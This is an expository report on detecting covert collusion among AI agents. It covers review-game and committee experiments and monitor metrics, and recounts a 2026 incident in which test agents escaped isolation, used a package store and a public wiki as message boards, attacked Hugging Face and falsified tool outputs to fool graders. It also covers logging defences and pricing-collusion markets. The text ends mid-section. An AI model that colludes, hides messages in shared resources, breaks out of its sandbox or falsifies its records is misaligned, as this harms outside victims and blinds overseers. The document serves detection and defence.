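# Detecting covert coordination among AI agents from their logs and message traffic

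## What covert coordination is and how its detection is measured

AI agents coordinate covertly when they adjust to one another in ways their operator did not intend and cannot readily see. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools or messages to carry out a task and has its own context (the text it works from). Operators run agents in groups that write software, review one another's work, set prices or vote on a recommendation. Anyone checking for covert coordination has to rely on the log, the stored record of the agents' actions, tool calls, messages, times and results.

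Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) devised a game that shows how little a single message may reveal. Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes. In each episode, both solve a task and then judge the other's answer, which they may accept only after receiving the other's complete tool log. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE* that these logs typically run to between 3,000 and 17,000 characters, while the channel carries about 1,000 characters per episode. The complete log never arrives, so the rule requires the agents to reject every answer. They receive a short summary of checks and results instead, and their verdicts sound sensible. Cahyono (2026) quotes an agent in *Sticky Collusion* that accepted because "Bob's evidence supports the saved no_bug assessment".

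Any one of these verdicts could come from a conscientious reviewer, but the sequence looks worse. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, no agent accepted without the log in the first episode, and every agent of the untrained model had done so by the sixth. Across ten models, both agents accepted in 14 to 85 percent of episodes, although nobody had told them to. The game gives 10 points for each verdict that matches the true quality of the work, and the work is correct about 87 percent of the time, so accepting blindly earns 8.7 points on average and following the rule earns 1.3. Blind acceptance harms the operator by letting errors through. The untrained reviewers rejected only a quarter of the defective work.

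### Teamwork, common causes and collusion

Agents that act alike may be doing what the operator wants. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) describes simulated committees in which agents debate for four rounds and then vote between the option that the evidence supports and a "target" that a colluding group would push. In 600 of the episodes, some members had an extra instruction with an honest motive, and when there were at least two such members, they also had a private channel for this permitted teamwork. All of those members voted for the target in only 2 percent of these episodes, so a private conversation is weak evidence of collusion.

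Agents can also behave similarly because of a common cause. In another 150 episodes, the committee's chair posted a public note about costs that favoured the target. Members who then argue for the target are responding to the note and would do so even if the other members were absent. Many language-model agents run on the same model, which is itself a common cause. Cahyono cites work in which models of one family converged on the same choice more often than other models did when they could not communicate.

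Tacit collusion differs from similar behavior with a common cause because each agent's conduct depends on the other's. Two pricing agents may each learn that a price cut brings a price cut in return, and settle at a high price without exchanging a message. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) models a market maker and a market taker in a financial market, and studies theoretically when their learning can hold prices above fundamental value without intent or communication. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) blurs the distinction between tacit collusion and common causes by counting coordination that emerges "from shared incentives" as tacit, which would include some agents that never react to each other.

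Collusion by agreement requires a message and another agent's consent. One pair in Cahyono's runs of the review game agreed openly: "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) made consent a separate step. They offered agents in competitive games a secret channel, described it as unfair to the other players, and opened it only if a chosen partner also accepted. Ten of twelve models accepted the offer at least 98 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 always accepted, but only 30 percent of its offers led to a working channel because Claude Sonnet 4.5, the partner it chose most often, refused.

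Of the 45 colluding pairs that Cahyono analysed in the review game, 9 began with an explicit agreement. The other 36 began without one, and Cahyono classes them as cases of an agent privately relaxing the rule. Whether those 36 pairs colluded or merely drifted in parallel depends on which definition is used.

### Two definitions of collusion

Collusion is coordination that serves a group's own ends at the expense of others or against the operator's rules. The agents that take part form the coalition. A monitor is the person, program or model that reads the records and raises alarms, and it usually does not know who is in the coalition or how large it is. Researchers have defined collusion precisely in two main ways.

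The older definition comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*. The ordinary idea of collusion includes a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a joint benefit at someone's expense. They kept only the benefit. The harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, and they did not want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. Formally, let U be an agent's expected payoff, and let π and π′ be two joint policies, that is, two complete ways for all the agents to behave. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π, for a set of at least two colluders C against a set of victims V, if

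- U(π′) > U(π) for every agent in C, and
- U(π′) < U(π) for every agent in V.

Strong collusion adds that both π and π′ are Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

This definition works well where payoffs are explicit. Zeng and Rudzicz adopt it for their games, where a score table shows who gained and who lost. It fits the review game poorly because it requires the victims to be players. The review game has only two players, both of whom earn more by accepting, and the loss falls on the operator. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, raise the same objection using the July 2026 incident in which agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. No agent ended up worse off, and the victim was an outside company. They also doubt that language models have consistent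 utilities to compare, and point out that an agent may collude in one round and be a victim in the next.

Their own definition drops payoffs and looks at what agents do. A group of two or more colludes at a given time if it meets three conditions:

1. Communication: all members have been in contact by then, directly, through intermediaries, or by observing each other's past actions.
2. Harmful action: every member takes an action that the operator or another outside party regards as harmful.
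3. Causality: for each member there is some communication without which it would not have taken that action.

This definition also covers tacit collusion, because observing past actions counts as communication. For Rose and colleagues, mere coordination requires no communication and does not have to leave anyone worse off.

Only the third condition separates collusion from a common cause. To check it, an investigator has to rerun the episode without the message and see whether the harmful action still follows. A log can't show this because it records only what happened. The tools may have changed files or accounts that nobody can restore, and a language model's output varies from run to run, so a single rerun would settle little. Rose and colleagues therefore drop the third condition in practice and require only that communication and harm occur together.

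The drawback of the reduced definition is that it counts some behavior with a common cause as collusion. Suppose two reviewers chat about every task, and each learns separately, from the same feedback, that it gains nothing by rejecting. They have communicated and both break the rule, so they meet the definition even if neither influenced the other.

Something similar seems to happen in the review game. Cahyono saved the history of each colluding pair and resumed it with one thing changed. When the reward stopped without notice, pairs still accepted each other's work in 78 percent of episodes for GPT-6-Luna and in all of them for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When the past chat was also deleted from both agents' memory, the rate fell to 0 for GPT-6-Luna and 45 percent for Gemini, but stayed at 100 percent for DeepSeek. Mutual acceptance therefore depended on past messages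 in GPT-6-Luna and hardly at all in DeepSeek, although the records looked similar. Deleting a message afterwards is a weaker test than never sending it, because its effects may survive elsewhere in memory. With the reward off and a new partner that never accepted, the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. Much of the apparent collusion in this game is probably each agent's own habit of accepting work.

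Getting those answers required a research environment and 1,325 runs across the whole study. Rose and colleagues mention a less demanding substitute, Granger causality, which tests whether earlier communications help predict later harmful actions. It needs only the log, but it can also give a positive result when a common cause prompts first the communication and then the harm. A finding based only on logs therefore supports the claim that agents communicated and did harm, but leaves open whether the communication caused the harm.

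### Instructed and emergent collusion

Experimenters study two kinds of collusion. Instructed collusion is ordered in a prompt. For example, NARCBench, the test suite of Rose and colleagues, orders a random subset of agents to steer a decision and gives them a private channel in which to plan it. Emergent collusion arises without such an order, as in the review game. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference with a weight λ, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on a hidden goal relative to the group's official one. Collusion is emergent when the prompt sets λ to zero but the agents behave as though it were above zero.

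Covert coordination does not require an intent to deceive. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) describes how the incentive can arise. If agents achieve their main goal better by colluding and are penalized only when caught, then secret collusion scores higher than honest work, and honest work scores higher than open collusion. A badly specified objective is enough to create this ranking.

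Some experiments fall in between. Zeng and Rudzicz gave agents the means to collude and let them choose whether to use it. Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but added a sentence saying the decision was theirs; 1,802 agents joined and 560 refused.

Many detectors are developed on instructed collusion because it is far easier to produce and label, which is a reason for caution about their results. When Rose and colleagues applied five such detectors to the review game, three performed at chance and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.

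### What a monitor may see

Monitors differ greatly in how much they can access. At the least, a monitor has the results, such as verdicts, votes, prices and test scores. *Colosseum* uses these to calculate regret, which is how much better an agent or group could have done with another available choice. A coalition is "Δ-collusive" if its choices leave the group's official objective at least Δ below the level reached in normal operation. The measure needs a task whose outcome someone can easily recompute with different choices by the coalition, and few real deployments have such a task. Results alone can also mislead, because a long run of mutual acceptances in the review game would be entirely proper if the logs had fitted through the channel.

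The next record shows who contacted whom, when, and how much they sent. In the review game, the sizes alone prove that an acceptance broke the rule, because a log of 3,000 characters cannot have passed through a channel that carries 1,000. The sizes do not show whether the agents had agreed on the acceptance.

A monitor needs the text of agents' messages to detect covert coordination, but what agents say can differ from what they do. Nakamura and colleagues distinguish direct collusion from attempted collusion, in which agents plan together "on paper" but then often choose harmless actions, and from hidden collusion, which a reader of the conversation would miss. They conclude that neither messages nor actions alone are enough to detect collusion.

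The fourth layer is written reasoning, where the operator keeps it. The transcript, the part of the log that holds one agent's text and tool calls in order, then includes notes that the agent never sent. In published runs of the review game that Luo and colleagues examined, 98 of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. One such note reads "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". Rose and colleagues ran the same game on an earlier Qwen model and found written collusive reasoning in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. The first figure counts any loosening of the rule, while the second counts only explicit accounts of colluding, and an agent can decide to be lenient without mentioning its partner. Rose and colleagues also counted an episode as collusive if a single agent accepted. Still, a monitor that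 searches the reasoning for talk of collusion would have missed nearly all of the 229 episodes.

The deepest layer is the model's activations, the internal numerical state from which it produces text. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads this state rather than the text. Using one requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a closed model does not have. Motwani and colleagues also distinguish passive monitors, which only read, from active monitors, which can insert messages into a channel or alter an agent's state. Only an active monitor can directly test what causes an agent's behavior.

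### False alarms, recall and AUROC

Most monitors give each case a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the monitor flags. Recall is the share of collusive cases that it flags, and can be interpreted only alongside the false-alarm rate at which it was measured. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen collusive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one.

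In the invented example below, two monitors score the same 1,000 honest and 100 collusive cases. Both monitors produce the same distribution of scores for the honest cases.

| Score | Honest cases (both monitors) | Collusive cases, monitor A | Collusive cases, monitor B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 or more | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 70 to 89 | 90 | 70 | 5 |
| 40 to 69 | 200 | 15 | 5 |
| below 40 | 700 | 5 | 30 |

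At a threshold of 90, both monitors flag 10 of 1,000 honest cases, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and recall is 10 percent for A and 60 percent for B. At a threshold of 70, the false-alarm rate rises to 10 percent, and A has the higher recall, at 80 percent compared with 65 percent for B.

In calculating the AUROC, a tie within a band counts as half a win. A collusive case in A's top band scores higher than the 990 honest cases in the lower bands and ties with 10, so it wins 99.5 percent of comparisons. The figures for the lower bands are 94.5, 80 and 35 percent. Weighting these figures by the share of A's collusive cases in each band gives 0.10 × 0.995 + 0.70 × 0.945 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.35, or about 0.90. The same calculation for B gives 0.79. A is clearly the better monitor by AUROC, yet it misses nine in ten collusive cases at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. AUROC averages over every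 possible threshold, including many that would flag hundreds of honest cases and be impractical for any operator with a large log, especially if collusion is rare.

Real monitors can also rank differently by AUROC than by recall at a low false-alarm rate. Mohsin and Rahman scored 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 honest episodes before the committees voted. A probe trained on NARCBench had an AUROC of 0.76 and a recall of 0.07 at a 1 percent false-alarm rate. A language model that read the public conversation had a lower AUROC, 0.67, but a higher recall, 0.25. Another of their probes had an AUROC of 0.91 but a recall of only 0.45.

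A strict false-alarm rate is also hard to measure with few honest episodes. With 1,900 of them, a 1 percent rate means 19 false alarms, which is enough for a usable estimate. The part of NARCBench that tests transfer to new kinds of task has 72 runs, half of them honest, so a single false alarm is almost 3 percent. For one model, Rose and colleagues report a best recall of 0.38 on this part at 1 percent false alarms, but that figure depends heavily on the scores of the one or two highest-scoring honest runs.

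## Collecting the records: what OpenAI's logs showed and missed in 2026

A monitor can score only recorded activity, and two incidents in the summer of 2026 showed how much depends on those records. In the first, agents that OpenAI was testing used an internal package store as a message board and then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held records of this incident for two months before it understood them. In the second, agents left about 18,000 posts on a public German wiki, and outside researchers made the incident public.

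### The message board in the package store

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. All of them could install software from Artifactory, OpenAI's internal package store, and they found they could also leave text there for other agents to read.

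METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the main board between July 8 and July 13. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

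Most of these agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject such answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, although OpenAI's version of the test had no such grader.

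The board clearly changed what agents did. On July 11, after one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, the share of agents on the board that took part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. Their tasks had not changed, so a common cause is a poor explanation for the jump. The written reasoning also supports this. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

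### Who noticed what, and when

OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26, dates the first message on the board to May 12. The table lists the later signs that reached a person or triggered an alarm.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who noticed | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About May 26 | An agent uses the message board, and agents reach the internet despite a ban | An internal team | None reported |
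| June 27 | A scan of network ports inside the research environment | A security monitoring tool, then on-call responders | They trace it to an ExploitGym run that uses the store as a message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 4 to 6 | The store fails under heavy agent traffic, and somebody has gained administrator access | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | They rebuild the store and close the known weaknesses; evaluations resume on July 7 |
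| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face | It asks whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| July 19 | Unusual identity-related calls from accounts linked to the store | A security monitoring tool | OpenAI begins to stop the runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Credentials in the agents' files match ones that Hugging Face had replaced | OpenAI and Hugging Face | They connect the two investigations, and OpenAI goes public on July 21 |

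The responders on June 27 had the right explanation two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Agents in ExploitGym have to break into software, so a port scan may have looked normal. Contact between agents that were supposed to be isolated was much stranger, but OpenAI had no rule making it a reason to stop a run.

The information also didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or what the contact between agents meant. They saw a compromised server and rebuilt it. This cleared the board as a side effect, but agents were leaving each other messages again by July 8.

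By July 19, agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Their use of identity services, not their communication, set off the alert that finally led to the discovery. OpenAI connected the attacks to Hugging Face by comparing records. Its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store in its own investigation.

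OpenAI had monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but OpenAI improved the system's recall using what it learned from this incident, and it gives no false-alarm rate. For an earlier alert to help, responders would also have had to act differently than they did on June 27. OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

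OpenAI is the only source for all of this. The terms of METR's investigation excluded how OpenAI detected and responded to the incident, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

### The posts on the German wiki

In late August, the researchers Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen searched the public internet for traces of AI agents. They asked an AI model which kinds of website an agent with restricted access might still be able to write to, then searched sites of those kinds. They published their findings on September 4 as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The message board was on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade.

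Willison (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that agents made test edits on May 11 and began posting to DseWiki on May 24. On June 2 a human moderator noticed the posts and deleted them as spam. Activity surged on June 16, with about 13,000 edits in a week. It fell to zero on June 22 and returned briefly on July 1 and 2. The agents appeared to be working on timed research tasks, and they left each other answers. They noticed the moderator's deletions and adapted to them, so an investigator should copy such a site before anyone cleans it up.

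Reports of the activity's size and duration vary depending on what they count. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, while ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports about 18,000 posts and nearly 17,000 edits. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* gives a duration of six weeks, which fits the interval between the first and last successful posts. Fortune (2026) gives roughly two months, which is closer to the interval if it is measured from the first test edits.

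The people who found the posts had no access to OpenAI's logs and had to rely on outside evidence to attribute them. ICT Business reports that about 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but anyone can rent it, so this alone would not prove that the edits came from OpenAI. OpenAI has since acknowledged the activity on the German wiki. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers have kept finding other sites where agents had gathered.

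The finders consider the wiki agents a separate group from the Hugging Face attackers. As Fortune (2026) explained on September 9, the wiki agents had permission to use the web, whereas the attackers had broken out of a sandbox. This means the runs were separate, but not necessarily the models. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved in the attack had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May. The same habit from training could therefore explain both incidents, and only OpenAI's records of which model produced which post could settle whether it does.

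### The dispute over disclosure

OpenAI's critics object mainly to what it left out of its account of the Hugging Face attack. Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks, and that others in the company, including legal advisers, had resisted attempts to widen the investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false and said the wiki activity did not belong in that account because it was unrelated to Hugging Face.

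Willison doubts that there was a cover-up, because the evidence was on public websites. But Fortune reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked for more openness as early as July 25. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he wanted OpenAI to release the details of the attack so others could study them.

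OpenAI's answer reasonably describes the scope of one report, but it is a less convincing reason for saying nothing about the wiki posts. OpenAI itself lists unauthorized communication in training among the causes of the Hugging Face incident, and the posts would have been relevant evidence about how common that behavior was.

### What METR and Redwood had to work with

Two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says it disclosed in the text any removal that was important to the conclusions.

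On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face. METR identified the writers of three, and a more detailed search by OpenAI identified the writers of six. The sample is small, but the 95 percent confidence interval for six out of 15 is about 16 to 68 percent, which rules out anything close to a complete collection. A larger check by OpenAI put the share of messages with identifiable writers at roughly 30 percent.

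OpenAI then searched for all ExploitGym transcripts that mentioned the board's location, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR found the exact action behind 93 and an agent responsible for six more. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent. The sample does not quite support "well over", because 99 out of 100 is also compatible with a true share of 95 percent. Still, searching for the board's location worked far better than searching for signs of the attack, since investigators can list only the signs they already know.

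The test measures completeness only for the main board, but agents also communicated in other parts of the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication in the store. METR finds this figure plausible but did not examine it closely.

The transcripts had other gaps. When a sandbox reset, the agent lost its recent memory and the same stretch of activity was missing from the transcript, which METR estimates at 3 to 4 percent of the total. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and METR does not know why.

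Individual actions in the logs had no timestamps, so METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock, such as the date in a web server's reply. The median error was 12 seconds across about 139,000 checks, but these came mostly from stretches with many clock readings, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Errors that large matter when working out which agent copied another. For example, three agents seem to have falsified a tool's output before another agent shared a way to do so. Either they discovered the method independently or the estimated times are wrong.

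Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for any team to read in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators, although they found no case of it lying.

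### The falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. METR thinks the true share is somewhat higher, because its automated search missed some known cases. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsification entirely. All the examples METR found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but it cannot rule out subtler ones. The agents wanted to fool the grader they imagined, and METR found little sign that they were trying to deceive people. It found no case of an agent successfully changing an earlier entry.

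OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, but METR found false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both statements can be true if the graders and monitors read some other log, though METR guesses that a grader would have used transcripts like those METR received. METR's finding is more specific, so an operator should plan as if it is right.

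A transcript is therefore partly the suspected agent's own account, and a monitor has to check it against a record made elsewhere. The agents' written reasoning was more reliable in this incident. OpenAI found that they described their attempts at deception very openly in their reasoning, and METR found no evidence that they had manipulated it. That is a good reason to keep the reasoning, though later models may not be as open.

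### Which fields to store

Most of these gaps correspond to a field that the operator could have stored at the time.

| Record | What to store | Problem in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run | A unique identifier, the task, the batch, the exact model version, the budget and the parent run | METR had to work out which agent stood behind which name |
| Action | The tool, its full input and output, and start and end times from the platform's clock | METR had to estimate the times |
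| Reasoning | The full text, stored apart from the tool records | OpenAI's monitors of reasoning did not run on these evaluations |
| Shared resource | Every read and write, the account used, and the item's full name, properties, size and contents | Agents communicated in several parts of the store, and METR had a copy of only one |
| Network | Every outgoing request and the response, recorded at the gateway | Agents that were meant only to read the web posted on a wiki |
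| Life cycle | Every start, stop and reset, with its cause | Nobody could tell METR why so many agents stopped on July 12 |
| Alerts | The alert, the evidence, the decision and the person who made it | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |

The network record should include requests that a filter classifies as harmless reads, because the filter can be wrong. For shared resources, names and properties matter as much as contents, since agents can put text in any field that others can see.

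### Linking each action to an agent

Names that agents choose for themselves are a poor basis for an investigation. On its early visits, METR thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project. On the third visit, it learned that this was an agent's name and that a later agent with the same task had also adopted it. The wiki posts carried 3,700 distinct self-given names, but the number of agents could be higher or lower. Nineteen identities on the message board had published cryptographic keys by the end of July 13 so that others could verify their messages. A valid signature shows that the holder of a key wrote a message, but not which run holds the key.

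The program that launches the agents should therefore issue the identifier, together with a credential that works only for that run. Every service then logs the credential, so an investigator can match the service's records to the transcript exactly. This helps only if services refuse anonymous requests. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for the package store, so the store could not distinguish one agent from another. OpenAI removed this credential in early July, but the rebuilt store still accepted some writes from agents that had not logged in.

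The other identity fields help distinguish collusion from innocent behavior that resembles it. The task and model fields show which agents have the same task or model, which can make them act alike without coordinating. The parent field identifies permitted teamwork. OpenAI lets some agents launch helpers and exchange messages with them through an official tool, so each legitimate team forms a tree that starts from a single run. A monitor should look for contact between runs in different trees.

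Existing tracing standards cover much of this. OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard, records each operation as a "span" with a start time, an end time, its own identifier and the identifier of the span that triggered it. All spans from one request share a trace identifier, and a companion web standard, W3C Trace Context, defines how services pass these identifiers to each other. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI add standard names for the agent, the conversation, the model and each tool call.

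These tools were designed for finding faults in software, and their usual settings can omit records an investigator needs. The conventions leave out the text of prompts and outputs unless the operator chooses to record it. Many installations also save storage by keeping only a sample of traces. If an operator keeps a random 10 percent of runs, it will have both sides of a conversation between two given agents only 1 percent of the time. A standard trace also follows only direct calls from one program to another. Two agents that communicate through a shared store appear in separate traces, which stay unconnected unless the operator links them.

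### Treating shared resources as channels

Any resource that one agent can change and another can observe is a possible channel, even if it has no messaging function and the agents never planned to use it that way. OpenAI found that message boards in training often began when an agent saved a note for itself or tested a service. Another agent then found the note and inferred that other agents were present. In the ExploitGym runs, agents could see traces of each other's package installations before any of them had written a message.

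To find possible channels, an operator can list every service that agents can reach and record which runs can change it and which can observe it. The list should include caches, code repositories, shared drives, issue trackers and any public website that accepts contributions. If two runs from different trees can both change and observe a service, it needs full logging or a separate copy for each run.

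Investigators can then use the log to map which runs might have received information from which others, by drawing an arrow from run *i* to run *j* whenever *j* reads an item that *i* wrote earlier. Graph methods from fraud detection can take the resulting network of possible contacts as input. Building the network requires a log of reads, but many services log only writes. An arrow shows only that information could have passed. When METR matched messages to their readers, it counted a reading only if the agent had done something with the message.

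Counting entries can reveal a channel before anyone reads a message. The section of the store that held the main board contained about 20 million entries, of which 1.2 million belonged to messages and files. METR judged on a first inspection that less than 5 percent of the rest looked like ordinary use. An operator that knew the normal volume and form of entries could have noticed this within a day or two. The earlier board had already generated enough traffic to crash the service in early July.

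Channels can also connect agents that never run at the same time. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model recovered material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. Operators should copy shared resources and then clear them between batches. Otherwise, a monitor that checks only simultaneous runs will miss part of the exchange.

### Keeping records that agents cannot alter

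Agents should have no account that can write to the log store, and the log store should share no passwords or administrators with the systems it records. In the OpenAI incident, agents read 956 secrets from the company's infrastructure on July 19, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. On July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the store that held the message board, OpenAI made the copy that METR used. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents altered the messages but cannot rule it out. If OpenAI had copied each entry to a separate system as it arrived, METR would not have had this doubt.

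A hash chain makes later changes visible. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The log stores with each record r a fingerprint that also depends on the one before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), r(n))

Anyone who alters record 50 has to recompute every later fingerprint. If the operator regularly copies the latest fingerprint to a place the agents cannot reach, the altered chain will not match the copy. The method protects a record only once it is stored, so it would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, which were already false when the log received them.

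Only comparison with an independent record can reveal that kind of falsehood. Suitable records include the network gateway's log, the access logs of the services that agents use, and a list of the processes that ran in each sandbox. The recorder has to sit outside any machine that the agent might take over, since some agents in the incident gained control of the machine that hosted their sandbox. The check works in both directions:

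- For each tool call in the transcript, look for the matching event in the system logs. If there is none, the transcript may describe something that did not happen.
- For each event in the system logs, look for the tool call that explains it. If there is none, the transcript may be incomplete or false.

Honest agents will produce mismatches too. METR traced one message to a background program that an agent had started and that was still posting hours after the transcript ended. Resets and badly synchronised clocks also cause mismatches. The operator should therefore measure the mismatch rate on ordinary runs and investigate runs that exceed it.

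If checking every event is impractical, a random sample can still bound the share of mismatches. When all *n* sampled events match, the true share is below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence, which is 3 percent for a sample of 100 events and 1 percent for 300. The bound applies to the collection as a whole, so the sample could easily miss a single false transcript among thousands.

### What retention and privacy cost

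Both incidents came to light long after they began, which is a reason to keep records for months. With a 30-day limit, OpenAI would have lost everything from before June 20 by the time it connected the two investigations on July 20, including the first message and the sighting in late May. With a 90-day limit, it would have kept both but lost the first file that an agent is known to have written to the store, which dates from April 20, one day before the cutoff.

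Storing transcripts probably costs less than reading them closely. At an assumed 5 million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts come to about 26 gigabytes of text, which fits on a memory stick. METR's $400,000 in computing credits is about $300 per transcript, although the credits also covered repeated searches and other experiments. The same effort for 20,000 agents would cost about $6 million. An operator can afford to store far more than it can read closely, so the stored fields have to be good enough to identify the relevant runs cheaply.

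Privacy is a harder constraint. In ordinary use, transcripts contain customers' documents and personal data, and tool outputs can contain passwords. The message board held working credentials for Hugging Face, which anyone with a copy at the time could have used. Commercial secrecy also limits access. OpenAI removed some figures from METR's report to protect its intellectual property.

A workable compromise is to keep different log fields for different periods. Identifiers, times, item sizes and fingerprints reveal relatively little about customers, so an operator can keep them for a year or more. It can encrypt the full text, restrict who may read it and delete it sooner, unless an alert puts deletion on hold. The hold should cover every run that used the same shared resources, because the agents that triggered the alert may be only a small part of the group. If no alert comes before the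 text is deleted, an investigator can still establish that two agents were in contact, but not what they agreed.

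## How language-model agents collude in pricing and auction experiments

Investigators need to know what collusion looks like before they look for it in a log. Simulated markets are a good place to learn this because the experimenter sets costs and demand, and so can calculate what honest competitors would charge. The agents in these experiments usually make money for the firms that run them, at the customers' expense.

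### The repeated pricing game

Calvano and colleagues (2020) used a simple market to test whether basic learning algorithms would collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put language models into the same market, and several later studies have copied it. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 a unit to make. In each round both set a price at the same time, then learn both prices and their own sales and profit. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

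q₁ = 100 × A₁ / (A₁ + A₂ + 1) units, where A₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) and A₂ = e^((2 − p₂)/0.25).

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. A seller that cuts its price takes some, but not all, of its competitor's customers.

The competitive price is about $1.47. It is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and sellers that both charge it earn 22.29 each per round. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would charge, is about $1.92 and brings in 33.75 per product.

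When two sellers both charge $1.92, each has a reason to undercut the other. According to the formula, a seller that cuts its price to $1.66 while the other stays at $1.92 earns about 41, and the other's profit drops to about 20. High prices can still last in a repeated game if each seller expects a cut to provoke further cuts.

The usual measure of collusion is an index of profit:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

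Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. In one experiment by Fish and colleagues, sellers earned 28.62 on average, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under perfect collusion, so Δ = (28.62 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.55.

Some studies report prices instead, and the two measures can differ because profit barely changes near the monopoly price and falls above it. Two sellers that both charge $1.80 have a profit index of about 0.9, although their price is only about three quarters of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both charge $2.31, the index is only 0.14 because few customers buy.

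### High prices without any messages

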